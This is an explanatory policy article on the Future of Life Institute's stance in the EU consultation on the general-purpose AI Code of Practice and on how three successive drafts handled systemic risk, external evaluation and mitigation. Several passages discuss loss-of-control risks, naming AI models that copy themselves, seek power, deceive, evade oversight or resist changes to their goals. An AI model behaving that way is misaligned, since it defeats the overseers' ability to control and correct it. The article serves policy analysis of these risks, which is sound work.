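# The Future of Life Institute's 2024 response to the EU consultation on the general-purpose AI Code of Practice

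## The consultation and the law behind it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary document that AI companies can follow to show that they meet certain duties under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The duties concern general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. In the summer of 2024, before drafting began, the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models under the Act, asked the public what the Code should contain. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation that works on the risks of powerful technologies, submitted a response about models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models.

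### Two levels of duty

The EU AI Act places its duties on a model's provider, meaning the company or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on how they trained, tested and evaluated the model, and to give it to the AI Office on request. They must also give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk.

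Article 55 of the EU AI Act adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack. The article doesn't specify which tests are good enough, how much risk is too much, or whether anyone outside the company has to do any of the testing. Most of the argument over the Code's safety rules has been about those gaps.

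Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and can spread at scale along the value chain. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

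A regulator cannot easily apply a definition like that to a particular model, so the law also sets a numerical threshold. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) in total. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, describe it as one of several relevant approximations. The Commission can therefore also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can also change the threshold.

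### What a code of practice is for

Article 56 of the EU AI Act makes the AI Office responsible for getting codes of practice written. A code should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It should also identify the types and sources of systemic risk and set out measures for assessing and managing these risks in proportion to their severity and probability. The AI Office may invite providers to help draw up the codes. Civil society organisations, including FLI, "may support the process", which is a weaker role. The article set a deadline of 2 May 2025. If no code was finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules of its own.

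A provider that signs the Code gains a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. It can rely on the Code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a formal technical standard that the Commission requests from European standards bodies. A provider that meets such a standard receives a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities start by assuming it has met the duties the standard covers. Signing the Code does not give a provider this presumption. The Code's text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on a website it runs about the Act, includes the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

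A provider that declines to sign still has every duty in the Act, and it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signing mostly changes a provider's dealings with the regulator. The Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories keep to their commitments, and that other providers can expect more requests for information. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office could enforce them a year later for new models and two years later for models already on the market.

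The original Act also let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, though the Act did not fully specify the consequences. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, removed that power by replacing the paragraph that contained it. The Commission still has to assess whether a code is adequate and publish its assessment.

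### The questionnaire

The European Commission opened the consultation on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, and announced it in a press release, *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Respondents had until 10 September. According to The Decoder, industry groups objected that six weeks over the summer holidays was too short, and the AI Office moved the deadline to 18 September.

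The European AI Office's questionnaire, *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), had 28 questions in three sections. Questions 1 to 9 covered transparency and copyright, which concern all general-purpose models. Questions 10 to 25 covered systemic risk, and the last three covered how to monitor and revise the Code. Respondents could skip any question. The table lists the topics relevant to FLI, in questionnaire order, with the fixed answers respondents could choose from.

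| Topic | Questions | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk taxonomy | 10–11 | Three options on whether a list of risks is complete; a tick list of eight sources of risk |
| Risk identification and assessment | 12–17 | Agreement scales for nine assessment measures and eleven evaluation practices |
| Technical mitigation | 18–21 | Agreement scale for eleven measures |
| Internal governance | 22–25 | Agreement scale for twenty measures |
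| Review of the Code | 26–28 | A ranking of three triggers for revision, plus "other" |

The consultation also included open questions about examples of good practice, the difficulties providers could face, and how to adjust the rules for small companies. Nearly every written answer was limited to 700 characters, a little over a hundred words.

Question 10, for example, listed systemic risks in three groups. The first, malfunctions, included bias and discrimination, misinformation and harm to privacy, major accidents, and loss of control, meaning models that act against human intent or, for example, replicate themselves. The second, malicious use, included disinformation, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offensive hacking. The third covered broad harms, such as those to public health or democratic processes. Respondents could declare the list comprehensive,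 ask for "further or more specific" risks, or tick "I don't know". They had no option for saying that some of these risks deserved stricter treatment than others, or that one of them did not belong on the list.

Respondents had to make such points in the text box. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights organisation whose completed form is public, used almost all of its 700 characters on question 10 to argue that the taxonomy should refer to infringements of fundamental rights instead of harms, since people affected by a model would struggle to prove harm. It had to shorten "fundamental rights" to "FR" to fit the limit. A serious legal argument like this would normally take a few pages.

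The main weakness of the agreement scales was different: they measured support for measures that were only vaguely defined. Question 13 asked which of nine risk assessment measures providers should take in addition to testing, and one was "third-party involvement in risk assessment". Someone could tick "strongly agree" because they wanted an accredited outside auditor with the power to block a release, or because they thought companies should let a few academics visit when it suited the company. Question 15 had the same problem. It said external evaluators should have "appropriate levels of access to the model", but didn't specify how much access was appropriate, which was the disputed point. The scale in Question 13 was also uneven. Respondents could agree strongly, agree somewhat, neither agree nor disagree, disagree, or say they didn't know, so there were two levels of agreement and only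 one of disagreement.

The lists also determined which remedies respondents were offered. The eleven technical mitigations in question 19 included data cleaning, output filters, "unlearning" of harmful capabilities and limits on a model's access to tools. They did not include stopping a training run or deciding not to release the model, though respondents could add either under "Other". Question 28, on revising the Code, asked respondents to rank planned reviews, alerts from experts, and independent monitoring of the field. Respondents who ranked planned reviews first could not show through that ranking whether they wanted them every six months or every three years.

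The last page of the form was the useful part for respondents with detailed proposals. They could upload one Word document there, using a template organised by the topics of the Code's working groups. The AI Office warned that it might publish all contributions, but it promised only a summary based on aggregated data, with no direct quotation of respondents. Readers could learn from such a summary how many respondents favoured external evaluators, but not whose wording, if anyone's, ended up in the Code.

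The consultation drew 427 submissions, by the count in the European AI Office's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

### How the Code was to be written

The European AI Office's background document for the *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* stated that the answers would "form the basis of the first drafting iteration". The AI Office appointed independent experts to do the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. It selected them for expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests, and also considered gender and geographic balance.

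Working Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three divided up systemic risk along the lines of the questionnaire: Working Group 2 had the taxonomy and risk assessment, Working Group 3 technical mitigation, and Working Group 4 internal governance. Working Group 2 was to base its work on the taxonomy on a proposal by the AI Office.

Anyone who wanted to follow the drafting had to apply separately by 25 August 2024. The successful applicants formed the plenary. It first met online on 30 September, twelve days after the consultation closed, with nearly 1,000 participants. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, three drafting rounds were to follow. In each round, participants could comment in the working group meetings or in writing within two weeks.

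Providers also attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, the first of them on 23 October 2024. There is a reasonable case for this, since only providers can sign the Code and they know most about how their models work. But the workshops also gave the companies being regulated regular conversations with the drafters in small meetings, while a group like FLI mostly had written comments and a seat in a very large online meeting.

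The consultation was the first of several chances to influence the text. The AI Office later collected 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 on the second. The experts delivered the final Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

### FLI and the making of the Act

FLI had worked on the AI Act for three years by the time of the consultation. The organisation describes its purpose as promoting the benefits of technology and reducing the associated risks, and it is known for the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of principles for governing AI. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, the text had no rules for general-purpose models; the EU's legislators added them over the following two years. FLI's *Strengthening the European Union AI Act* page lists a position paper from August 2021 and a civil society letter on general-purpose AI from October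 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release drew wide attention to the subject. It is hard to establish how much FLI's papers influenced the legislators, because so many others were calling for similar changes by 2023.

FLI made its most specific demands in July 2023, when Parliament and Council were negotiating the final text. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, wanted a definition of general-purpose AI broad enough to include systems that act and plan as well as those that generate text. They opposed a separate class for "foundation models", the models on which others build applications, because providers might avoid the heavier duties by keeping European companies from building on their systems. The final Act does have two classes, but it divides models by capability and impact rather than business model, so this worry does not apply.

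FLI's central demand was that accredited third-party auditors approve a general-purpose system before deployment, certifying it only if the developer could demonstrate adequate mitigation and disclose the remaining risks. The paper argued that trusting "private corporations to self-police" would not protect people's health, safety and rights. Brakel and Uuk also asked for "know-your-customer" checks, under which a provider would find out how its business customers intended to use a model, check periodically whether they were using it that way, and restrict or withdraw access if a risk appeared. They also wanted to delete a clause in the Council's text that exempted providers who excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions.

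The Act as adopted has no such exemption for general-purpose models. However, Article 55 does not require certification by outside auditors, and know-your-customer checks remained only as one of the twenty governance measures in question 23. FLI had also asked for an independent EU agency, a place for civil society in regulators' talks with developers about planned releases, and access to models for vetted researchers. Instead of an independent agency, the EU set up the AI Office inside the Commission.

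Brakel and Uuk also urged legislators to regulate general-purpose AI in the law itself rather than in later implementing acts, mainly because they feared delay. FLI got a law with binding duties for every provider, but the detail went into a code that companies could decline to sign. In 2024 FLI therefore had to argue again for outside scrutiny of the most capable models, this time to the code's drafters.

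## What FLI wanted from the systemic-risk rules

FLI's response to the consultation does not appear to be publicly available. It isn't among the key documents listed on FLI's AI Act page, and the policy section of FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) covers its work on the Act but doesn't mention the response. The response's specific requests and wording are therefore unknown. FLI's general position is easier to establish, because it published several statements on AI policy between March 2024 and February 2025, and its staff co-wrote two studies of systemic risk that came out soon after the consultation closed.

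The Commission has released some of the responses under the EU's access-to-documents rules. Michael Veale, in *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*, asked for every response in January 2025 and eventually narrowed the request to 15 documents, most of them from public authorities. Robert Gorwa, in *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*, made a similar request a day later and narrowed it to 22 documents from model providers. Neither selection includes FLI's response. Veale also complained that the Commission had left out the Word documents respondents had uploaded with their forms, which in many cases were "the entire substance of the response". If FLI put its detailed proposals in such an attachment, a released copy of its form could lack most of them.

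FLI's other statements had different purposes. In March 2024, four months before the consultation opened, it published a manifesto for the next Commission under the heading "Europe must lead the way on innovating trustworthy AI". On 15 November it commented on a draft regulation about the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who can alert the AI Office to risks from particular models. It also wrote recommendations for the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments in Paris in February 2025. It published an interim version on 26 November 2024 and the final one on 6 February 2025. By then the first draft of the Code was out, so a request in the summit papers may be a reaction to the draft rather than something FLI had already asked for in September.

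### Risk taxonomy

In its final summit recommendations, the Future of Life Institute called for red lines on autonomous replication, power seeking and deception. A red line is a limit that a model must not cross, whatever its benefits. Autonomous replication means a model copying itself to other computers without a person's approval. Power seeking usually means trying to gain resources, access or influence beyond what a task needs, and deception means misleading the people who use or oversee the model. These risks mostly fall under what the questionnaire calls loss of control.

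If the Code lists replication as a systemic risk, a provider has to assess it but could still decide that a small risk was acceptable given the model's usefulness. A red line would be a prohibition, so the provider would not have that choice.

The proposal only works if someone can tell when a model has violated it. Replication is fairly easy to test for. Testers can give a model access to some servers and see whether it manages to copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to a new machine. Power seeking is harder to identify, because an AI agent that rents extra computing capacity to finish a job may be doing exactly what its user wants. A ban on deception would also need exceptions, for instance for a model that plays a bluffing game. The rules could forbid either a capability or a behaviour. A model that can copy itself when told to, but never tries to otherwise, would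 violate a rule against the capability but not one against the behaviour.

Research by FLI staff and outside co-authors took a much broader view of systemic risk. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez, Guppy and colleagues (2024) analysed 86 documents selected from 1,781 and identified 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. They also identified 50 sources of risk, meaning conditions that contribute to such harms. Prominent sources included gaps in knowledge, difficulty in recognising harm and the unpredictable course of AI development.

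The 13 categories include discrimination and environmental harm as well as loss of control, so FLI's researchers are concerned with more than remote catastrophes. But a literature review shows what academics have written about, and a risk doesn't become more likely because many papers mention it. The taxonomy is a good argument for a long list of risks, but it gives a drafter little help in deciding which of them deserve a red line or most of a provider's safety budget.

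The Center for Data Innovation's *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation "Future-Proof AI Act"* (2024) recommended, among other things, that the Code distinguish actual risk from speculative risk. The Center, a think tank that promotes policies meant to maximise the benefits of data-driven innovation, filed the ten-page response on 17 September, the day before the deadline.

There are good reasons to want this. A provider can compare its measures against discrimination or fraud with real cases and see whether they helped. It has much less evidence to work from when nobody has observed the harm, and a regulator could use a sufficiently vague danger to justify almost any demand. Time and money are also limited. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, argued in *EU AI Act: Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft Comments* that heavy effort on some of the listed categories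 would leave risks "more grounded in recent evidence" short of resources.

Civil rights groups made a similar complaint. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) objected that the first draft neglected evidence-backed risks to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". Unlike an innovation think tank, it wanted stronger protection against current harms. Drafters who accepted the distinction between actual and speculative risk would still have had to decide whether it meant more or less work for providers.

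The AI Act itself covers foreseeable harm and considers severity as well as probability, so providers cannot ignore every harm that has yet to happen. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000 people has an expected loss of 100 lives a year, the same as a fault that kills 100 people every year. The fault would give regulators a steady record of harm, but the accident would probably leave no record for centuries, and by then it would be too late to prevent the deaths.

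Nobody can supply the one-in-a-thousand figure with any confidence. The Future of Life Institute's own annual report quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that no current activity by AI companies provides "any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety". FLI therefore can't show that the probability of uncontrolled replication, for example, is high. But the lack of an estimate is a poor reason to set the risk aside, because finding out whether it is speculative requires testing. The Center's distinction is reasonable if it means that providers must say how good their evidence is for each risk. But FLI has the better argument if the distinction lets providers put off looking for evidence, since nobody would then find out whether the speculative risks are real.

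### Risk identification and assessment

FLI's most consistent request was for outside checks on AI companies' work. In July 2023 it wanted accredited auditors to certify models before release, and in February 2025 it asked for independent third-party verification. "Verification" is a looser word than "certification" and could mean only confirming that a company ran the tests it claims to have run. FLI's 2023 position suggests that it wanted something stronger, though the Code's drafters could have satisfied the weaker reading at much lower cost to providers.

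Providers and other respondents already disagreed about risk assessment measures by the time drafting began, according to preliminary consultation results that the AI Office presented on 30 September 2024. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The EU AI Act Newsletter* includes these results in its summary of FLI's newsletter.

FLI's position had some expert support. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer, Schreier and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures from the literature. The experts came from five fields: AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination and bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They rated how far they agreed that a measure would be effective against a given risk and technically feasible, and chose their preferred combinations of measures.

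Three measures did best: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. Each had agreement above 60% in all four risk areas the survey covered, and each appeared in more than 40% of the experts' preferred combinations. The experts also rated a broad range of the other measures as effective. This is useful to FLI, but it makes the survey less useful to a company with a limited budget, which needs to know which measures it can leave out.

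The sample is small for an advocate to rely on heavily. The 76 experts were spread over five fields, an average of about 15 per field if each belongs to only one. Even if all 76 had rated every measure and were a random sample of the world's experts, a result of 60% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so small differences between measures mean very little.

The experts were also giving opinions about audits, not evidence that audits work. In 2024 few experts could have seen a rigorous outside audit of a frontier model, let alone compared audited models with unaudited ones. Risto Uuk, the lead researcher, had co-written FLI's 2023 demand for outside auditors, so readers may also want a team with no position on the matter to repeat the result. The result still has some value, because specialists in fields as far apart as nuclear risk and discrimination supported outside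 audits. They might well disagree about which risks are real, but an audit can cover risks from both fields.

The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) gives a better idea of what FLI expected from independent experts, although it concerns the Commission's panel, not auditors under the Code. FLI wanted the selection rules to name specific technical fields, including training methods, model evaluation, safety engineering and cybersecurity, alongside fundamental rights, ethics and social science. It wanted this partly because a precise list would show technical people that the job was meant for them. FLI also wanted the panel to have enough technical depth to evaluate advanced models, and it wanted attention paid to how one systemic risk might amplify another.

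FLI also proposed that the rapporteur (the panel member who leads a piece of work) and the contributing experts assigned to it should be able to see a provider's documents. They would keep access for as long as the task required plus 30 days, or longer if they could justify an extension. This is a compromise between analysis and security, since each additional person who reads a company's confidential files could leak them. The feedback leaves open how much of a model an external evaluator should see under the Code.

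### Technical mitigation

None of the three measures the surveyed experts rated highest changes the model itself. In its public statements from this period, FLI also said little about engineering and more about when a company should stop.

The final summit recommendations asked for the Code to match the Seoul commitments, which 16 technology companies made voluntarily in May 2024, ahead of an AI summit in South Korea. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if their mitigations were insufficient.

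FLI's use of the Seoul commitments as a standard makes sense as a minimum, though it had not thought voluntary promises were enough. When the companies announced the commitments, FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, told Euronews that "goodwill alone is not sufficient", according to FLI's annual report. A provider that had already promised to hold back a dangerous model could hardly argue that a rule requiring this was unworkable, and putting the promise in the Code would give the AI Office a reason to ask whether the company had kept it.

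The weakness of this approach is that companies set their own thresholds. A provider could set the threshold for "intolerable" so high that no foreseeable model would reach it, and still comply fully. Red lines would partly solve this because they would set the same limit for every provider. Outside verification would help only if the verifier could question the threshold as well as the company's measurements.

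### Internal governance

FLI based its case for stricter governance on companies' incentives. In 2024 it launched the AI Safety Index, in which an independent panel assessed the safety practices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and Zhipu AI. Some companies had early safety frameworks and did risk assessments, while others lacked even basic safeguards. The panel judged that the companies aiming for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, had no adequate strategy for keeping it under human control. According to FLI, a consistent theme was that profit pressure led companies to cut corners when they had no independent oversight.

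The index is decent evidence that practices varied widely between companies, which supports having common rules. It is weaker evidence for the cause, because lack of time, scientific ignorance or disagreement about the risks could also explain a missing safeguard. A rule written to restrain greedy companies may do little for companies that don't know how to make a model safe.

While the consultation was open, FLI's *EU AI Act Newsletter #60* (2 September 2024) led with a recommendation by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that the EU take inspiration from SB 1047, a Californian bill. The bill would have required developers of models trained with more than $100 million in computing resources to disclose and follow a safety and security plan. The plan had to address "critical harm", which the newsletter summarised as incidents causing mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. FLI made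 the bill the centre of its US work that year and was disappointed when the governor vetoed it.

A published plan that binds the company is a plausible model for a European code, and it would have given outsiders something definite to check. But the bill defined harm much more narrowly than the AI Act does. Widespread discrimination would count as a systemic risk in Europe but would not easily fit a definition based on deaths and financial damage. FLI's support for the bill shows that it could accept rules focused on catastrophes, but not that it wanted Europe to drop other risks from its rules.

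The expert survey adds one governance measure, sharing security information, which goes beyond the Act's duty to report serious incidents. This could let other companies fix a weakness that one company had found, but a detailed report could also help an attacker if it came out before they fixed it.

### Review of the Code

The questionnaire listed expert alerts as one of the triggers for revising the Code. FLI's known views on such alerts come from its comments on the scientific panel. These comments show how much agreement FLI thought experts should need before a regulator paid attention, though they are not about revising the Code itself.

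The Commission's draft required a qualified majority of the panel's members to support an alert, a higher threshold than the simple majority FLI wanted. FLI pointed out that an alert doesn't automatically lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk, so a high threshold would block information without preventing hasty decisions. It also argued that a lower threshold would be faster and would better reflect "the precautionary principle needed for emerging technologies".

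FLI's figures imply a panel of 60 experts. It wanted at least one from each of the 27 EU countries and the four members of the European Free Trade Association, which left 29 places for experts from anywhere. An alert would need 31 votes, compared with 40 if the qualified majority were two-thirds. Because the rule required a majority of all members rather than of votes cast, an absence or abstention would have the same effect as a no vote. The 31 guaranteed European experts could narrowly outvote the other 29, which FLI presented as a safeguard for opening the remaining places to the rest of the world.

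The argument for a simple majority is sound as long as the AI Office can examine alerts with little effort. If the panel sent many weak ones, officials might begin to discount them all. As a partial remedy, FLI proposed that the AI Office publish a summary of its decision to act or not to act on each alert, while protecting trade secrets. The panel would publish the alerts without details that identified a model or provider. Outsiders could then see how often the Office dismissed its experts' alerts, even if they couldn't always tell which company an alert concerned.

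FLI also wanted to keep the panel current and independent. It asked for a fresh call for candidates whenever an expert was dismissed, because people on a reserve list might have fallen behind the field or others might have gained relevant experience since. It asked the panel to consult civil society, academia and industry when preparing an alert. It also wanted experts' declarations of interest, and the minutes and attendance lists of hearings, published online within two weeks. Consulting these groups conflicts somewhat with FLI's wish for faster alerts, since it takes time and a provider that learned of an alert in preparation could start lobbying against it.

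## How the three drafts treated systemic risk

The experts chairing the Code's working groups wrote the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which came out on 14 November, eight weeks after the consultation closed. It had boxes of open questions throughout. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed on 19 December, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on 11 March, about three weeks late.

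In the second and third drafts, the chairs added notes on what they had changed and why. They usually credited comments to groups such as "providers" or "stakeholders" rather than to named organisations, so readers can see which arguments the chairs accepted, but not whether FLI's response included them.

All three drafts required providers to write a safety and security framework, describing how they would assess and manage risks in general, and a report on each model, showing how they had applied the framework. The framework resembles the safety plan in SB 1047, the Californian bill that FLI supported. The idea could have reached the Code without FLI's response, because Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical mitigation, had recommended that the EU take inspiration from the bill.

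### Risk taxonomy

The list of risks that every signatory had to assess shrank from six to five to four.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed |
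| Automated AI research | Listed | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Listed | Only if the provider selects it |

Automated AI research means using AI models to develop further models. The first draft listed it as a separate risk because it could greatly speed up AI development and lead to unpredictable new models. The chairs then merged it with loss of control, which seems reasonable, since a company that hands its research to AI may also lose track of what it is building. But the third draft required at least one scenario, an account of how the harm could come about, for each listed risk. After the merger, a provider could meet that minimum with a scenario about a model copying itself and write none about automated research.

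The chairs also treated automated research more concretely in the third draft than before. Providers had to tell the AI Office whether significant risks could arise while a model was still in development, for example from AI that made a company's researchers five times as productive. If such risks arose and the facts changed materially, the provider had to update its assessment at the next development milestone, unless it had completed one in the previous 12 weeks. This would have given the regulator some warning of a danger inside the company before any product reached the market.

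In March, the third draft moved discrimination from the mandatory list to an appendix, where it was an example of a risk "for potential consideration". The chairs had kept it on the mandatory list in the second draft, noting that a model could transfer illegal discriminatory patterns to many systems built on it. Under the third draft, a provider had to assess discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose such a risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The appendix also included risks to privacy, the environment and democratic processes, as well as child sexual abuse material.

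The chairs wrote that some of the risks they had removed were serious, but that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, dealt with them better. Their legal argument has some merit, because the Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and a small, old model can reject job applicants unfairly just as easily as an advanced one. However, the Act's definition also names fundamental rights. Rules for individual products also apply late, when many companies may already have built on the same flawed model. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute on AI and data, made the general case for regulating models by comparing them to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of separately certifying every vehicle that uses one.

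The Center for Democracy and Technology had already criticised the first draft for neglecting fundamental rights, and the third draft neglected them further. In March 2025 several lawmakers who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission objecting that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary. They argued that a code of practice should not narrow a law the legislators had agreed. Calling these assessments voluntary slightly overstates the change, because a provider that foresaw a qualifying risk still had to assess it. But the provider would decide for itself whether a risk qualified, and it would have an obvious reason to conclude that the risk was not specific to its model's advanced capabilities.

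The chairs covered loss of control in more detail with each draft. They gave it a single sentence in the first. By the third, they covered self-replication, self-improvement, deception, evading oversight and resistance to changes in a model's goals, and included "power-seeking" in a separate list of sources of risk. In February 2025, FLI had recommended red lines on replication, power seeking and deception. The chairs included all three in the third draft, published in March, as matters for providers to assess, but did not prohibit any of them.

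In the second draft, the AI Office also warned that it might move the list out of the Code and into its own guidelines, because the definition of systemic risk has to be the same for providers that sign the Code and those that don't.

### Risk identification and assessment

The first draft set out the basic method. Providers would work out how a model could cause each harm, test the model with "best-in-class" evaluations, and sort the results into tiers of severity. They would also test during training, for example at every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and repeat the relevant evaluations at least every six months after release.

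The chairs' second draft, in December, added key performance indicators (KPIs), mostly numerical targets for judging whether a provider had done what it promised. It proposed that 80% of the evaluations used for the highest risk tier should be state of the art, and that larger companies should spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety work. For the highest tiers, it also proposed that engineers spend 75% as many hours on elicitation as on the company's largest non-safety project. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full abilities, for instance by giving it tools or further training.

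The third draft dropped every KPI, and the chairs told readers not to expect any in the final Code. Their main objection was that many of the targets were vulnerable to "specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet a target without achieving the target's purpose. This objection is fair for the hours target, which rewards slow work. It is less convincing for the KPI that required providers to report the uncertainty in all their evaluation results, which is hard to game. The chairs kept this requirement as an ordinary duty in the model report, so less was lost by dropping this KPI than it might seem.

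The change in the definition of a state-of-the-art evaluation method probably mattered more. In the second draft, a method qualified if most AI safety researchers would accept it as one of the best available. In the third, it qualified if it was reasonably regarded as state of the art under "relevant industry consensus", or if the AI Office confirmed it in guidance. An industry can agree on a standard more easily than thousands of researchers can, and a provider can check it more easily. But the companies under assessment would help decide what counted as a good assessment, at least until the AI Office issued guidance.

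The chairs also abandoned the six-month cycle. Providers would instead update a model's report when they had reason to believe the risks had changed materially. This avoids retesting unaltered models, but it depends on providers noticing when the risks change.

External evaluation was the most disputed part of the drafts. Under the first draft, signatories were to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. No category of model was exempt, although the chairs asked when such testing would be unnecessary or counterproductive. Signatories also had to state in their frameworks when a decision to develop or release a model would need input or authorisation from outsiders, including government bodies. This came closest to the outside approval FLI had wanted in 2023, but each company would still have chosen when to require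 it.

Providers objected that there were too few qualified evaluators, that external assessment could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the measure could become a "de facto pre-approval regime". Other respondents wanted mandatory testing. In the second draft, the chairs required external assessors only if a provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess a particular risk itself. A provider that searched in good faith and found nobody qualified could rely on its own assessment and explain why. The chairs also reassured providers that they could disagree with an assessor's recommendations and that the results were due only at deployment.

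The third draft again required external assessment by default, from 2 November 2025, for every systemic risk the provider had identified. It exempted two kinds of model. The first was a "safely derived" model, such as a smaller version, made directly from a model that had already gone through the Code's process and posing no greater risk than that model. The second was a model at least as safe as one already on the market. To use this second exemption, a provider had to show, among other things, that its model had no additional capabilities and scored no higher than the older one on any relevant benchmark.

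These exemptions would have been little use to a company releasing the most capable model in the world, because that model would almost certainly beat its predecessors on some benchmark. The rule therefore applied where outside testing was most valuable. The comparison with a safe reference model was the weak point, because a model on the market before 2 May 2025 could serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's process, provided nobody had shown it to have serious flaws and the company knew enough about it. A new model could avoid external assessment by resembling an older one that no outsider had assessed.

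Companies could also refuse an evaluator who would not protect their confidential information, even if that left them without one. In that case they had to count the lack of outside assessment as added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable. The chairs had chosen the November start to give the market for evaluators time to grow, and they clarified that companies could choose their own evaluator and didn't have to use the AI Office.

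The third draft dealt with evaluators' access much better than the consultation questionnaire did. Where necessary, evaluators would be able to see the model's written reasoning, train the model further, and use a version without its safeguards. The chairs suggested that 20 business days would usually be enough time. A provider needed to give only the lowest level of access that allowed rigorous work, so providers and evaluators could still disagree about what was necessary. After release, researchers would get protection from retaliation and free credits to study the model. In most cases they would have to wait no more than 30 days to publish their findings, compared with 60 days in a KPI in the second draft.

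External risk assessment remained disputed. On 20 March, the think tank interface (2025) called mandatory assessment before deployment "fiercely contested" and argued that stringent outside checks were vital. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, some technology industry bodies called the external risk assessments "burdensome". The third draft demanded more than the second, but no assessor could stop a release. The company made that decision and had to report whether and how outsiders had informed it.

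### Technical mitigation

The chairs never wanted to prescribe particular safety techniques. They thought a fixed list could become outdated or even counterproductive, so they planned to commit providers to an outcome, acceptable risk, instead. The second draft encouraged providers to consider six types of technique, including filtering training data, training a model to refuse certain requests and restricting it to vetted users. The third draft added tools for managing groups of AI agents, such as reputation systems and incident monitoring, and required providers to use whatever mitigations were necessary to bring risk to an acceptable level.

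The first draft left it to companies to decide what risk was acceptable. Each company would define a tier of risk that was intolerable without safeguards, and the conditions under which it would halt development, withdraw a model or delete it. It could also define conditions for going ahead, such as better safeguards or a cost-benefit analysis. In February 2025 FLI asked for the Code to match the Seoul commitments, which the chairs had listed among their sources and the drafters had been working from since the previous November.

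The second draft came closer to solving the problem that companies set their own thresholds. Providers would, where possible, have defined their tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale", which would have let the AI Office see when one company tolerated a risk that another refused to accept. The chairs removed this requirement from the third draft because it contradicted the freedom they had given providers to define tiers in different ways. The two did conflict, but the chairs resolved the conflict in the companies' favour. They also made tiers mandatory only for the four listed risks, after respondents said that tiers might not suit other risks.

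Under the third draft, a provider that found a risk unacceptable had to reduce it, for example by adding safeguards or keeping the model off the market, and then reassess it before proceeding.

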